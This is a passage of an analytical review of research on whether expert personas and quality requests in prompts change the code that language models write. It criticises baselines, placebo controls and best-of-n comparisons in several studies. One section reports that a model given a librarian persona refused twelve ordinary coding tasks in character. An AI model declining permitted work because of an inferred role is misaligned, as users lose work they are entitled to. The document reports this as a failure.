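A model might also score lower even though its code works just as well, because following the request for concise code with few comments could lose it marks for depth or clarity. Hu and colleagues say that expert personas generally made answers longer, which counts against this explanation, but the coding persona may have been an exception. Reading the twenty answers or running their code would settle this fairly quickly.

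### Instruction following against recall

Hu and colleagues attribute their results to when a model learns each ability. It learns facts, coding knowledge and basic reasoning in pretraining, then tone, format and when to refuse in instruction tuning. They suggest that a persona strengthens the abilities learned in instruction tuning and interferes with those learned in pretraining, possibly by activating an instruction-following mode at the expense of recall.

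Some of the data support this. Llama shows most of the pattern the researchers describe for Qwen. With matching personas, its scores rose for roleplay, reasoning, science and extracting information from text, and fell for coding, maths and the humanities. If the account is right, models trained harder to obey system prompts should also react more strongly in both directions. Hu and colleagues rank Llama highest in this respect and Mistral lowest. Of the three instruction-tuned models in the table, Llama's accuracy on knowledge questions fell the most and its refusals of harmful requests rose the most, while Mistral changed the least on both.

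The coding scores don't follow that order, because Mistral's fell the most. Its scores also fell in all eight categories, including writing, roleplay and extraction, where the account predicts gains. The average persona lowered its coding score as much as the coding expert did, so the cause may have been the system prompt itself, which Mistral doesn't have by default. Mistral's coding score without a persona also looks suspiciously high, because it beat Qwen's and Llama's by a wide margin even though Mistral did worse than both on the knowledge test. Somebody should check that baseline before relying on the drop.

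Qwen's average coding score across all twelve personas was slightly higher than its score with no persona. The eleven personas other than the coding expert averaged about 7.55. This is hard to explain if a persona pulls a model away from what it learned in pretraining, because playing a humanities scholar should then have lowered Qwen's coding score too.

The largest body of evidence for lost recall comes from MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest personas and to 66.3% with the longest. With so many questions, chance can't explain a drop that large, but it isn't clear that worse recall caused it. In the paper's main results table, Qwen lost nothing in science and the humanities, where its persona was an expert in the subject. It lost about 5 points in each of the other two subject groups,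 where Hu and colleagues had no matching expert and used a "helpful assistant" persona instead.

The same persona reduced Llama's accuracy on social science from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Losing access to knowledge alone should not push accuracy below guessing, so the persona probably disturbed how Llama chose a letter. The researchers put the persona before five worked examples and compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D, so a formatting problem is quite possible.

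It is also debatable whether coding depends mainly on recall. The model has to write a program that meets a description, and ordinary instruction tuning raised HumanEval scores for four of the six base models in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*. Reasoning is just as hard to classify. Hu and colleagues list it among the abilities that come from pretraining, yet they credited better formatting when the reasoning score rose by 0.40. If they can assign a category to either side after seeing the results, their account is hard to refute.

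So the coding losses fit the account but don't test it. A direct test would run the programs and sort their errors by type. If a persona interferes with recall, the model should misremember more function names and arguments. If it instead makes the model overapply the qualities the persona lists, the programs should contain more unwanted input checks, as happened when Lin and colleagues asked for error handling.

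### Gains on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

The two models that gained are *reasoning-distilled*, meaning their developer trained them on the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Hu and colleagues report that all twelve personas raised both models' average coding scores. The coding expert did about 0.2 points better than the average persona on each model, but with ten questions that difference is too small to mean anything.

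If the gain is real, it has little to do with expertise. Hu and colleagues attribute it to longer context, which they think triggers the reasoning that distillation had reinforced. Unlike İşcan, they did not test neutral text of the same length, so they can't separate the effect of length from the effect of having any persona.

The researchers also argue that the gains in reasoning, coding and science mirror the distillation data, but the gains are a poor match for the composition of those data reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

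| Type of example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 395,285 | 49% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% |
| General, including creative writing and role-play | 177,812 | 22% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 1% |

By this argument, maths should have gained the most. Averaged over the two models, the maths score fell slightly with a persona, while the science score rose even though science made up only about 1% of the examples. Hu and colleagues say the data contained no writing or roleplay, but DeepSeek included both.

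Comparing these models with the instruction-tuned ones doesn't isolate the effect of distillation either, because DeepSeek started from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which are not the instruction-tuned versions that Hu and colleagues tested. Hu and colleagues found that the distilled models almost never refused harmful requests and concluded that distillation had erased earlier safety training, but the starting models had not been through the same instruction tuning. The researchers also cut off each answer to a harmful request at 256 tokens, so a model that reasons at length before it answers may not have reached a refusal by then.

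The baselines are the strongest reason to doubt these results. Removing the default system prompt lowered the distilled Llama's coding score from 5.70 to 4.50 and raised the distilled Qwen's from 5.10 to 5.80. These changes are about as large as most of the persona effects. All twelve personas share the same baseline, so a baseline that was low by chance would make every persona look helpful, much as the plain prompt's low score distorted the interactions in Jadhav and colleagues' study. System prompts may also be a poor way to test these models. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B*, a page about one of the two models, repeats DeepSeek's advice to avoid system prompts and put all instructions in the user's message.

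The reversal is therefore weak evidence that personas improve code on reasoning models, but it does make it hard to conclude from the study that a persona always harms code.

### From a judge's score to a headline

TechRadar's headline is about people who tell an AI that it is an expert programmer. The shortest coding persona is the closest to that, and Hu and colleagues report that the shortest personas generally lowered scores the least. The drop of 0.65 appears to belong to the longest version, which includes a list of requests about correctness, edge cases and comments. A reader who deleted "you are an expert" from a prompt because of that drop would be relying on a result for a rather different prompt.

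The headline is also about how well the model does its job, but it is based on a judge's score. Two studies that did run tests, by Khojah and colleagues and by Jadhav and colleagues, found no clear effect of their developer personas on pass rates. Those studies used larger models, so they don't rule out real harm on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect the pattern to hold for larger models, but they haven't measured its size there.

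The article is more careful than its headline, saying that personas "likely" hurt maths and coding and that reasoning models respond differently. But it credits the University of Southern California paper with a warning against writing prompts that exploit a model's biases. That sentence comes almost word for word from an earlier paper by Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023). They were concerned that such prompts could reinforce social biases and contaminate training data. Neither concern bears on whether a persona makes code worse.

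Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows Where Persona Prompting Works And When It Backfires* states as a finding that a model trying to act like an expert "forgets the information it learned during its initial training". Hu and colleagues offered the shift away from recall only as a possible explanation. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found no reliable gain from expert personas, which readers may also take as confirmation, but it tested multiple-choice questions, mostly in science, and not code.

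### A detailed profile in place of a label

TechRadar advises explaining the task and supplying context instead of assigning a persona. Midolo and colleagues' results with repaired prompts support this advice, but Hu and colleagues did not compare the two approaches, so their experiment can't show whether detailed requirements avoid the harm of a general label. All three lengths of their coding persona describe an engineer without giving any facts about the project.

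*MIMEO* (Kassis, September 2026) compared a short label with a much more detailed account of an expert. It describes a tool that searches for a person's essays, talks and interviews, extracts principles and quotations, and uses them to write an instruction file for a coding agent. Kassis built files on four AI researchers, Andrej Karpathy, Richard Sutton, Kaiming He and Jeff Dean, each roughly 2,500 to 3,250 words long, and gave the files to Claude Sonnet 5.

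The three controls were an agent with no such file, an agent with a short instruction to approach every task as the named researcher would, and an agent with a profile of similar length that a language model wrote from memory.

Kassis then set four engineering tasks with 21 planted faults between them. In one, the agent reviewed about 120 lines of neural network training code with eight faults, including a leak of information from the validation data. Two language models marked the answers against a fixed list and gave half credit for partly identifying a fault.

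| Instructions | Faults found, first grader | Faults found, second grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 95.0% |
| One-line persona | 96.0% | 94.2% |
| Profile written from memory | 96.6% | 95.6% |
| Profile built from sources | 96.0% | 94.9% |

On these tasks, the results rule out a loss of ten points from the profile built from sources. They can't show a useful gain, because an agent with no instructions already found nearly everything. Kassis also wrote 16 scenarios in which the agent had to apply one of the experts' principles, and every version scored between 94% and 100%. None of these tests required the agent to write a working program, so the study doesn't show whether a detailed profile improves code. It also doesn't test project requirements, because its profiles describe people.

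The files did give the agent information it otherwise lacked. Kassis asked 20 questions about obscure statements by the four researchers, most of them requests for a particular phrase. The agent answered all 20 correctly with the profile built from sources, but never more than 10 without sources. A perfect score was almost certain, because Kassis had written the questions from the same material as the profiles. A simple keyword search of that material was enough to answer 15 to 17, so most of the benefit came from access to the information.

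On these questions, however, the one-line persona led the agent to attribute wrong positions to researchers. The four graders found this error in one to three answers with the one-line persona, three or four with the profile written from memory, and none with no persona. The numbers are too small to be significant on their own, but all four graders found the same pattern. A persona that supplies no information may still make a model less likely to acknowledge gaps in its knowledge. In code, the equivalent error might be inventing a function in an unfamiliar library, though Kassis did not test that.

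The personas also became harder to detect when the prompt contained more material about the task. Judges had to guess which of four researchers an answer was imitating, so chance would give 25%. On short, open-ended requests for advice, they recognised the profile built from sources in 63% to 92% of answers. When Kassis added about 7,000 characters of relevant evidence to the same requests, recognition fell by 18 to 23 percentage points for the three kinds of persona. On the engineering tasks, judges recognised the profile built from sources in 25% to 31% of answers. The judges read the added evidence too, which may have distracted them. Still, the pattern resembles the 2021 Codex test, where three functions in the prompt outweighed one comment. A coding agent in a real repository reads far more than 7,000 characters, so a sentence about expertise would probably have little effect there.

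When Kassis installed the profiles as optional reference files, the agent opened them in only 5 of 16 runs, so even a detailed profile could have no effect in the other 11.

Files that describe a procedure, which are closer to concrete requirements, have had mixed results. Kassis cites SkillsBench, where files chosen for 87 automatically checked tasks raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In SWE-Skills-Bench, which uses real software projects, 39 of 49 public files brought no improvement, and the average gain was 1.2%. The two benchmarks use different tasks as well as different files, so it isn't clear how much of the gap is due to the instructions themselves.

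## Personas that say nothing about programming skill

An expert persona changes the length and tone of a prompt as well as claiming expertise, so a fair test needs a placebo, such as a persona that has no bearing on the task. The effect of an expert persona then splits into two parts:

expert − no persona = (expert − irrelevant persona) + (irrelevant persona − no persona).

Only the part of the gain that a placebo persona doesn't also produce can be due to expertise. On the reasoning-distilled models that Hu and colleagues tested, that part was small, because personas from every field raised the coding score. A placebo is less useful when the expert persona had no clear effect, as with the senior developer persona that Jadhav and colleagues tested.

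The argument also depends on the persona being irrelevant to programming. Telling a model that it is a librarian gives it no information about how to program, but may make it less likely to attempt the task.

### Advantage, robustness and fidelity

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) sets out three aims for personas. *Advantage* means a model given the persona of an expert in the task's subject should do at least as well as a model with no persona. *Robustness* means irrelevant details, such as a name, should not affect performance. *Fidelity* means relevant attributes should change performance in the expected order, so that a persona with a degree does better than one who left school at eleven.

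Advantage is the accuracy with the persona minus the accuracy without one. Robustness is the lowest such difference among a group of irrelevant personas, so it should be zero. Fidelity is the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the expected order of the personas and the order of their scores, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Users don't always want high fidelity, since a faithful model would write worse code when playing a beginner.

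Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and maths. None of the tasks involved writing a program, so the results are only indirect evidence about code. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. The researchers also gave models irrelevant personas, telling them for example that their name was Gustavo or Yumi, or that their favourite colour was green. Such details should make no difference, but they had a significant effect in 14% to 59% of tasks. The effect was usually harmful, and the largest drop was almost 30 points.

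The 59% probably overstates the problem, because it is based on the worst of twelve names or six colours. If names made no difference, the worst of twelve could still show a significant drop by luck in up to about a quarter of tasks. But a regression that averaged over all the names and colours also showed a significant loss, so luck can't be the whole explanation.

The most useful result for the placebo argument is that matching the expert's field to the task made little difference. The researchers ranked each expert as working in an unrelated field, a related field or the task's own field. Each step up added only 0.2 points of accuracy, so a matching expert beat an unrelated one by about 0.4 points. Greater specialisation added more, 0.8 points per step. However, another language model wrote the specialised personas after reading each question. One of its examples for a maths problem is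 an expert in "computing the area of a circle", which also tells the model how to solve the problem.

### Eighteen descriptions of the user

In the largest test of irrelevant personas on code, the persona describes the user instead of the model. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, told models that they were assisting a particular kind of developer. The 18 personas combined a country (Brazil, India or Spain), a gender (woman, man or non-binary) and a level of experience (a junior with one year or a senior with seven). The researchers tested each persona, and a neutral prompt with no persona, on 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench.

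All 18 personas raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. It solved 36.68% of the problems with the neutral prompt and 41.20% on average with a persona. All 18 lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 67.58% with the neutral prompt. Gupta and colleagues give Gemini's average loss as 1.54 points, although their individual results average 1.67.

Nationality and gender say nothing about skill, but the number of years does. A senior user is an expertise claim about the writer of the prompt. Averaging the published results by experience separates the two:

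| Model | Neutral prompt | Nine junior personas | Nine senior personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6% | 65.4% | 66.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36.7% | 40.9% | 41.5% |

On GPT-OSS, the senior personas, with seven years of experience, brought a gain of 4.8 points, and a user with one year of experience brought a gain of 4.3 points. Almost all of the senior personas' gain therefore came from something other than seniority, though a researcher who tested only those personas might have credited it to the seven years of experience.

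### Answers that ran out of room

The most likely cause is that GPT-OSS finished more of its answers when the prompt included a persona. It often used up its token limit while still reasoning. The researchers retried the failures with higher limits, up to 64,000 tokens, but 3,928 of the 20,045 answers were still missing. The neutral prompt had 275 missing answers, while the personas averaged 203 each, with a maximum of 228.

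Gupta and colleagues left these answers out of their analysis of code quality. But the published pass rates correspond to whole numbers of problems only if the total is the full 1,055, so the missing answers seem to have counted as failures. If so, the neutral prompt had 72 more failures from missing answers than the average persona, but it solved only 48 fewer problems overall.

Differences among the personas support this explanation. Personas with more missing answers solved fewer problems (correlation −0.77), and each extra missing answer was associated with about half a problem fewer solved. At that rate, the neutral prompt's 72 extra missing answers would account for about 38 of the 48 problems. This figure is rough because it extrapolates beyond the range of the 18 personas. Among the answers that arrived, about 50% passed with the neutral prompt and 51% with a persona.

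It is still odd that the neutral prompt lost so many more answers, and the gap is too large to be chance. Perhaps GPT-OSS reasons for longer when the prompt doesn't describe the user, or perhaps the retries worked differently for some prompts. If the neutral prompt does lead to longer reasoning, the personas had a real effect, but a high enough token limit would remove it.

The researchers acknowledge that the missing answers, three-quarters of which were for hard problems, could distort the comparison. They don't explain GPT-OSS's gain. In their discussion, they treat the two models' results as agreeing and say that neutral prompts did better throughout, although GPT-OSS's pass rate was lower with neutral prompts.

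The neutral prompt is also the only one of the 19 that doesn't describe the user, so the study can't separate the effect of demographic details from the effect of describing the user at all. Adding a persona with a detail that isn't demographic, such as "a developer who lives near a park", would have helped separate them.

### A small loss on Gemini

Gemini's losses are smaller but harder to dismiss. Only one of the 18 was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. When the prompt described the user as a junior, non-binary Indian developer, Gemini failed 78 problems it had solved with the neutral prompt and solved 40 it had failed, a net loss of 3.6 points.

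All 18 personas scored below the neutral prompt, but these results aren't independent because they share one baseline, as in Hu and colleagues' study. Here that baseline is a single run with one answer per problem. Well over a hundred problems switched between solved and failed when a typical persona replaced the neutral prompt. Even if all of that switching was random, luck in the neutral run would produce an average gap this large only about 3% of the time. Gemini therefore probably did slightly worse with a persona, though repeating the neutral prompt a few times would have given a much firmer answer.

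Comparing juniors with seniors avoids the shared baseline. Gemini solved more problems for the senior in eight of the nine pairs matched on nationality and gender, by 1.1 points on average. This is some evidence of what *Principled Personas* calls fidelity, but there is no advantage, because Gemini did better still when given no information about the user. The seniority effect is also not much larger than the 0.8 points by which Spanish personas outscored Brazilian ones, a difference that ought to be zero.

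The descriptions clearly affected Gemini's responses. About two-thirds contained a greeting from the user's culture, such as "Olá" or "Namaste", and a third contained text in another language. Gemini's code also had a lower maintainability index, a score that combines length, complexity and the number of operations. The index was 75.6 with the neutral prompt, between 71 and 74 for the senior personas, and between 65 and 71 for the juniors. Gupta and colleagues suggest that Gemini wrote longer, more explanatory code for beginners, but concede that text in other languages may have inflated the line counts. The Indian personas, who received the fewest greetings and the least foreign text, generally had the smallest drops. GPT-OSS's responses almost never included a greeting, and its index did not change significantly.

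These effects may be larger than a developer would normally see. The researchers tried five ways of adding the background and chose the one that led the model to mention it most, so that any effect would be visible. An assistant that stores a user's profile in its memory may present it less prominently.

*Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which 59 people solved short programming tasks with a language model of their choice. Men's and women's code did not differ significantly in pass rate, complexity or style, but with only 97 submissions, the experiment could easily have missed a difference as small as Gemini's. In a separate collection of real prompts, women wrote "can you" more often and men tended to give more direct commands, but direct and indirect requests led to code of similar quality.

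### A librarian asked to write code

Salomon and colleagues went beyond names and nationalities and wrote biographies of several paragraphs, with a work history, preferences and minor inner conflicts. Two describe the thorough and minimalist engineers mentioned earlier, Maya and Ron, and a third describes Linnea, a research librarian included as a control for prompt length. The researchers recorded their hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

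Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 attempted each of the 12 tasks five times with each biography and five times without one. Each program's score is the share of test cases it passed.

| Persona | Opus 4.8, tests passed | Opus 4.8, length of answer | GPT-5.5, tests passed | GPT-5.5, length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | | 96.8% | |
| Maya, thorough engineer | 86.9% | +16% | 95.7% | −3% |
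| Ron, minimalist engineer | 89.7% | −30% | 96.0% | −25% |
| Linnea, librarian | 67.1% | −20% | 94.5% | −9% |

Neither engineer persona improved either model's score, but a perfect score would have added only 8 points for Opus and 3 for GPT-5.5. The researchers could not find fair tasks hard enough to leave more room for improvement, and before the main run they changed their plan to treat correctness as a background measure.

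On GPT-5.5, Linnea, the librarian persona used as a placebo, scored within 2 points of both engineer personas, so even a detailed account of an engineering career made almost no difference on these tasks.

With the Linnea persona, the share of tests Opus passed fell from 92% to 67%. In 55 of 60 answers, Opus included a disclaimer in character, for example that it was a librarian and not a software developer. Twelve answers contained no code and scored zero. In one of these, Opus offered to find some books and a database tutorial instead. The other 48 answers passed about 84% of the tests, so the answers without code account for most of the drop, but not all of it.

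Linnea's biography doesn't mention code or include an instruction to decline tasks. Opus inferred from her profession how she would respond. A model with high fidelity should behave like this, but in a coding tool the behavior is a failure. It also shows why fidelity and advantage can conflict. Being ready to act as a librarian who can't program doesn't make a model able to act as an engineer who programs better than the model does.

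All twelve refusals came from three of the four tasks that asked for a new program. Opus always wrote code when asked to debug or restructure existing code. Having existing code to work on may have made Opus less likely to refuse, but four tasks are too few to establish this.

The small number of tasks also weakens the claim that the two models differ. The planned analysis found a highly significant difference in how personas affected their correctness (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸), but it assumed that a persona has the same effect on every task. When Salomon and colleagues allowed for variation between tasks, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.12). Anyone can read the refusals in the published answers, but the researchers decided to count them only after seeing them. It is not known how often other tasks or professions would produce refusals.

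### One sentence in Ron's biography

Opus may have cut its output by 30% as Ron because his biography includes the sentence "The code you write is usually shorter than your teammates," which it could have treated as a request for short code. GPT-5.5, which ignored Linnea's profession, also shortened its answers as Ron, by 25%, which suggests that the sentence caused much of the reduction. Opus's shorter output is therefore not clear evidence that a model can pick up a working style from a life story.

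Testing the biography and that sentence separately would show which of them mattered. The developer personas that combine a job title with requests about the code have the same problem.

### Personality texts written for each task

*Personality-Guided Code Generation Using Large Language Models* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported large gains, in contrast to these small or harmful effects. The study gave models a personality from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types, such as INTJ (introverted, intuitive, thinking and judging). GPT-4o chose and described the type of programmer best suited to each task, and the coding model then solved the task in that role.

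The pass rate rose in 23 of the 28 combinations of seven models and four benchmarks, by as much as 12.9 points. The prompt without a personality already told the model to act as a programmer, so the job title can't be the cause. But the gains depended heavily on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Average change over seven models | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP Sanitized | +9.5 points | 7 of 7 |
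| MBPP+ | +3.5 points | 7 of 7 |
| APPS (500 interview problems) | +3.3 points | 5 of 7 |
| HumanEval+ | −0.5 points | 4 of 7 |

MBPP Sanitized and MBPP+ come from the same original collection, but MBPP+ corrects badly worded problems and wrong solutions. The gain from a suitable personality was almost two-thirds smaller on MBPP+. That drop would be surprising if the personality made the model a better programmer, but it might occur if the description was making up for something missing from the original problems.

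Guo and colleagues ran several controls with Qwen-Long, a model from Alibaba, on MBPP Sanitized. Together they are more informative than the headline result.

| Personality in the prompt | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None, only the role of programmer | 68.4% |
| The same type for every task (16 versions) | 65.7% to 68.4% |
| Standard description of each type | 65.5% |
| Type chosen for the task, name only | 73.3% |
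| Type and description written for the task by Qwen-Long | 74.5% |
| Type and description written for the task by GPT-4o | 80.8% |

None of the 16 personalities helped when Qwen-Long used the same one for every task. The researchers conclude that different tasks need different personalities, but their own figures make this hard to accept. Qwen-Long solved 66.6% of the tasks as an INTJ and 66.6% as an ISTJ, the two types that GPT-4o chose most often. Always picking the better of the two for each task would have reached 71.1%, far short of 80.8%. The standard descriptions are also evidence against the researchers' conclusion, because they cover all 16 types and brought no gain.

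The best version differs from the others in that GPT-4o wrote the text after reading the task. The paper prints one of these texts, for a function that lists the "lucid numbers" up to a given limit. It restates the task and describes how an INTJ would devise an efficient algorithm, handle edge cases and make sure the code performs well on larger inputs, which amounts to asking for those qualities. Other texts may have contained more specific hints about the solution. When Qwen-Long wrote its own descriptions, about half of the gain disappeared, as one would expect if part of the benefit came from a stronger model's reading of the problem.

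With a personality, GPT-4o solved 84.3% of the tasks on the first try and 93.9% within ten tries, compared with 82.0% within ten tries without one. A cue that only shifts a model toward its better answers should help mainly on the first try, as instruction tuning did for CodeLlama. Here the model also solved many tasks that it had missed in ten tries without a personality, which looks more like the effect of added information.

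The researchers repeated the experiment with the Big Five, a personality model widely used in psychology, and changed nothing else. The average gain on MBPP Sanitized fell from 9.5 points to 0.8. If any text written with the task in view could produce the benefit, the Big Five descriptions should have helped too. They may have said less about the task, but the paper doesn't include an example to check. Guo and colleagues argue that the Myers-Briggs types describe ways of thinking that suit programming, but that would not explain why standard descriptions of the same types didn't help. The paper also gives two scores for Llama 3.1, 81.0% and 74.9%, with what should be the same method, so the figures need checking before anyone relies heavily on them.

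A better placebo would give the coding model a description that GPT-4o had written for the same personality type but a different task. If the gain vanished, the personality was not responsible for it. Another version could ask GPT-4o for a note of equal length about the task that doesn't describe a person. If that note helped as much as the personality description, a developer could ask for the note instead.

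### Profiles fixed in advance

In a later experiment, *Agents with Feelings?*, Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed (2026) fixed all their persona texts before testing and used the same ones for every task and model. A planner, an implementer and a reviewer worked together on each program. In the main comparison, all three had the same profile, which was one of 54 combinations of personality and emotion, such as careless, outgoing and angry. The neutral profile described balanced traits and no particular emotion.

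The best profile beat the worst by 7.1 to 11.3 points in pass@1, depending on the model. This gap doesn't show how much any profile improved on the neutral one. The best and worst of 54 equally good profiles would typically differ by about 4.5 times the standard deviation of a single score, so a standard deviation of 2 points would produce a gap of about 9 points by chance. Some of the real difference probably comes from profiles that describe bad working habits from the framework, such as doing the minimum and acting before thinking, which a model can follow as instructions.

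Traits that sound useful did not reliably help. Teams with highly conscientious profiles revised their code more, even when it needed no changes, and used more tokens, but did not consistently solve more tasks. Teams with fearful profiles did the same.

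## Asking for readable, efficient and secure code in one call: the 2026 re-evaluation

*Beyond Passing Tests*, the systematic review mentioned earlier, also includes a large experiment on asking for quality without a persona. Its author, Prashank Kadam of the company Cerby, gave models the same tasks with and without a quality request and measured correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security separately.

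When the model wrote one program per task, the request did not consistently improve any of the four. For every model in the main experiment, a static analyzer found more maintainability problems in code written with the request than in code written without it.

### The tasks and the starting prompt

The main experiment used four instruction-tuned models: Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and Google's open models Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B. Kadam ran every configuration three times and reported the averages. The quality request was an "instruction naming the target dimension", which is the quality the task was meant to measure.

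For maintainability, Kadam used tasks from two older benchmarks: RACE, which *Beyond Correctness* (2024) introduced, and *NoFunEval* (2024). These were the main measures for single calls:

| Quality | Tasks | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HumanEval+ | pass@1 |
| Maintainability | RACE and *NoFunEval* | SonarQube issues per 1,000 lines, cognitive complexity, scores from two LLM judges |
| Efficiency | EvalPerf | Number of processor instructions, scored against reference solutions |
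| Security | CWEval, 119 tasks in five languages | Share of programs that both work and are secure |

The RACE maintainability tasks already came with specific requirements, such as a naming style, a length limit or a number of modules, and Kadam kept these in every prompt. The maintainability results therefore show what a general request adds to a prompt that already contains a specific one. A general request might have more effect in a prompt that doesn't otherwise mention quality, which is how most people would use it.

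### More issues on every model

The table shows each model's results from a single call, without the request and then with it.

| Model | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | HumanEval+ pass@1 | Efficiency score | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 → 26.6 | 96.4% → 97.6% | 78.1 → 77.9 | 74.9% → 66.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 → 33.2 | 81.3% → 80.1% | 79.4 → 76.2 | 45.0% → 43.8% |
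| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 → 33.6 | 96.1% → 95.2% | 78.1 → 72.4 | 49.5% → 60.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 → 32.9 | 89.2% → 91.1% | 73.4 → 71.9 | 47.3% → 46.3% |

Maintainability issues rose by 3.99 to 7.11 per thousand lines, with a margin of error of about 2. The programs also became 9 to 14% longer, not counting blank lines and comments. On average, each program had 0.26 to 0.39 more issues, or roughly one extra issue in every three programs.

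Length alone can't explain the increase, because the number of issues per line rose too. If the request had only added lines without changing the existing ones, the new lines would have to contain two to four times as many issues per line as the original ones. That is possible if the models added exception handlers, as they did in Lin and colleagues' experiment, because analyzers often flag handlers that catch too much. Sorting the new issues by rule would show whether this happened.

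The other measures of maintainability don't confirm that the code got worse. The change in cognitive complexity was within the margin of error on all four models. Claude Opus 5.5, which also served as a judge, rated the code from two models higher with the request, by at most 0.14 points on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-6.1 Sol, the other judge, found no clear difference on those two models. Both judges' scores were corrected for length, so longer programs shouldn't have had an advantage.

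The analyzer's findings are still meaningful. Kadam also rated 440 programs by hand, drawn from across the study's techniques, and those with more issues tended to get lower ratings (correlation −0.81). But one extra issue in every three programs may be too small a change to show up on a five-point scale. The results are good evidence that the request didn't make the code more maintainable, but weaker evidence that it made the code harder to maintain.

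With the request, the share of programs that both worked and were secure fell on three models and rose by 11.37 points on Gemma 4 31B. Only that gain and the 8.83-point drop on Opus exceed the margin of error, and the average change over the four models is less than 0.1 points. The drop on Opus was repeatable, since its best run with the request scored 67.1% and its worst run without it scored 71.0%. But the drop amounts to about ten of the 119 tasks, so another set of tasks could give a different result.

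The margins are also approximate for single calls, because Kadam calculated them for comparisons in which each technique used four calls.

### Choosing among four programs

Kadam also allowed each technique four, eight or sixteen calls per task. With four calls, the model wrote four programs, and a selection procedure discarded any that failed the examples in the prompt. It then kept the program with the lowest weighted count of findings from three analyzers (Pylint, Bandit and Safety). Generating several solutions and keeping the one that ranks highest is called *best-of-n*.

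Selection of this kind lowers the number of findings even if the prompt does nothing. Suppose that the number varies from program to program around an average μ, with a standard deviation σ. If the variation follows a bell curve, the lowest of four programs will have on average

μ − 1.03σ

findings. Any prompt will therefore look better when the model gets four attempts.

The next table gives maintainability issues per thousand lines for one and four calls.

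| Model | Plain prompt, one call | With request, one call | Plain prompt, four calls | With request, four calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.37 | 26.56 | 15.32 | 20.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.22 | 33.21 | 21.82 | 27.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.52 | 33.63 | 19.23 | 24.73 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.89 | 32.91 | 20.65 | 28.43 |

A researcher who compared one plain call with four calls that included the request would find fewer issues on all four models, and might credit the request. The difference consists of two effects:

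(request, four calls) − (plain, one call) = [(request, four calls) − (plain, four calls)] + [(plain, four calls) − (plain, one call)].

For Opus, the net change was −1.36 issues per thousand lines. Having four programs to choose from removed 6.05 issues, and the request added 4.69. The request added a similar number on the other models, between 5.3 and 7.8 at four calls.

This is why a fair test of any technique that uses several calls has to give the plain prompt the same number of calls. A developer who can make four calls should know what those calls would achieve without the technique. For someone who makes only one call, the relevant comparison is between the first two columns, and the request didn't help there either.

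The comparison may favour best-of-n, because SonarQube's count includes reports from the same analyzers that the selection procedure uses. Kadam therefore also compared the techniques on four measures that play no part in the selection: cognitive complexity, the Opus judge's score, CWEval and the exploit tests in BaxBench. With four calls each, the request did not clearly beat the plain prompt in any of the 16 comparisons (four measures on four models), and it did clearly worse in nine. Human raters also gave programs written with the request slightly lower scores, but the difference of 0.19 points was within the margin of error.

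Another objection is that Kadam sampled the open models at a temperature of 0.8 for the plain prompt but 0.2 with the request. The higher temperature produces more varied programs, which gives the selection procedure more to choose from. When Kadam repeated the plain runs at 0.2, they still had 0.6 to 2.2 more issues per thousand lines than the runs with the request, so temperature explains only part of the gap.

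Nine more models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3, were tested in the four-call comparison but not in the single-call one. For each model, code written with the plain prompt had 3.9 to 6.8 fewer issues per thousand lines than code written with the request. With DeepSeek V4-Flash, the best of four programs written with the request had more issues on average than a single program written without it.

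As the number of samples in best-of-n rose from 1 to 16, Gemma 4 31B's score on HumanEval+ fell from 96.1% to 90.9%, and Gemma 4 26B's fell from 89.2% to 85.5%. Kadam suggests that the selection procedure increasingly picked very short programs, which had few analyzer findings and passed the visible examples but failed the hidden tests. The request may have partly prevented this. With four calls, Gemma 4 31B solved 98.0% of HumanEval+ with the request and 94.0% without it. Gemma 4 31B also did better with the request on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, but gpt-oss-120b did 7 points worse. A team using best-of-n would do well to rank programs by more tests as well as by analyzer findings.

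### Contests held after training

HumanEval+ has been public for years, so current models have probably seen its tasks in training. Kadam therefore also measured correctness on 155 problems from Codeforces programming contests held after 1 July 2026, later than any of the four models' training data.

| Model | Plain prompt, one call | With request, four calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8% | 68.7% |
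| gpt-oss-120b | 21.9% | 22.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.7% | 28.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 23.6% |

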